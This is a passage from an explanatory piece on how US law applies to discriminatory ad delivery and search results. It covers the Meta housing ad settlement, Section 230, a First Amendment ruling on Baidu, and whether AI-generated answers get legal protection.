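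American law has been applied to online systems in those protected areas. In 2022 Meta settled a federal case over housing adverts on Facebook and agreed to reduce the differences, by sex and estimated race, between the people who were eligible to see an advert and those who saw it. The problem was similar to the one Sweeney found in arrest adverts, except that housing law gave the government a way to act. Such federal cases have since become less likely, because in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that disadvantage a group without proven intent.

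Someone who sued an American search engine over ordinary results would face two further obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others publish. In 2014 a federal judge in New York also ruled that the First Amendment protects a search engine's choice of results, and dismissed a suit by democracy activists who said that Baidu hid their writings. Section 230 may give AI answers less protection, because the company's own system writes the text, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.
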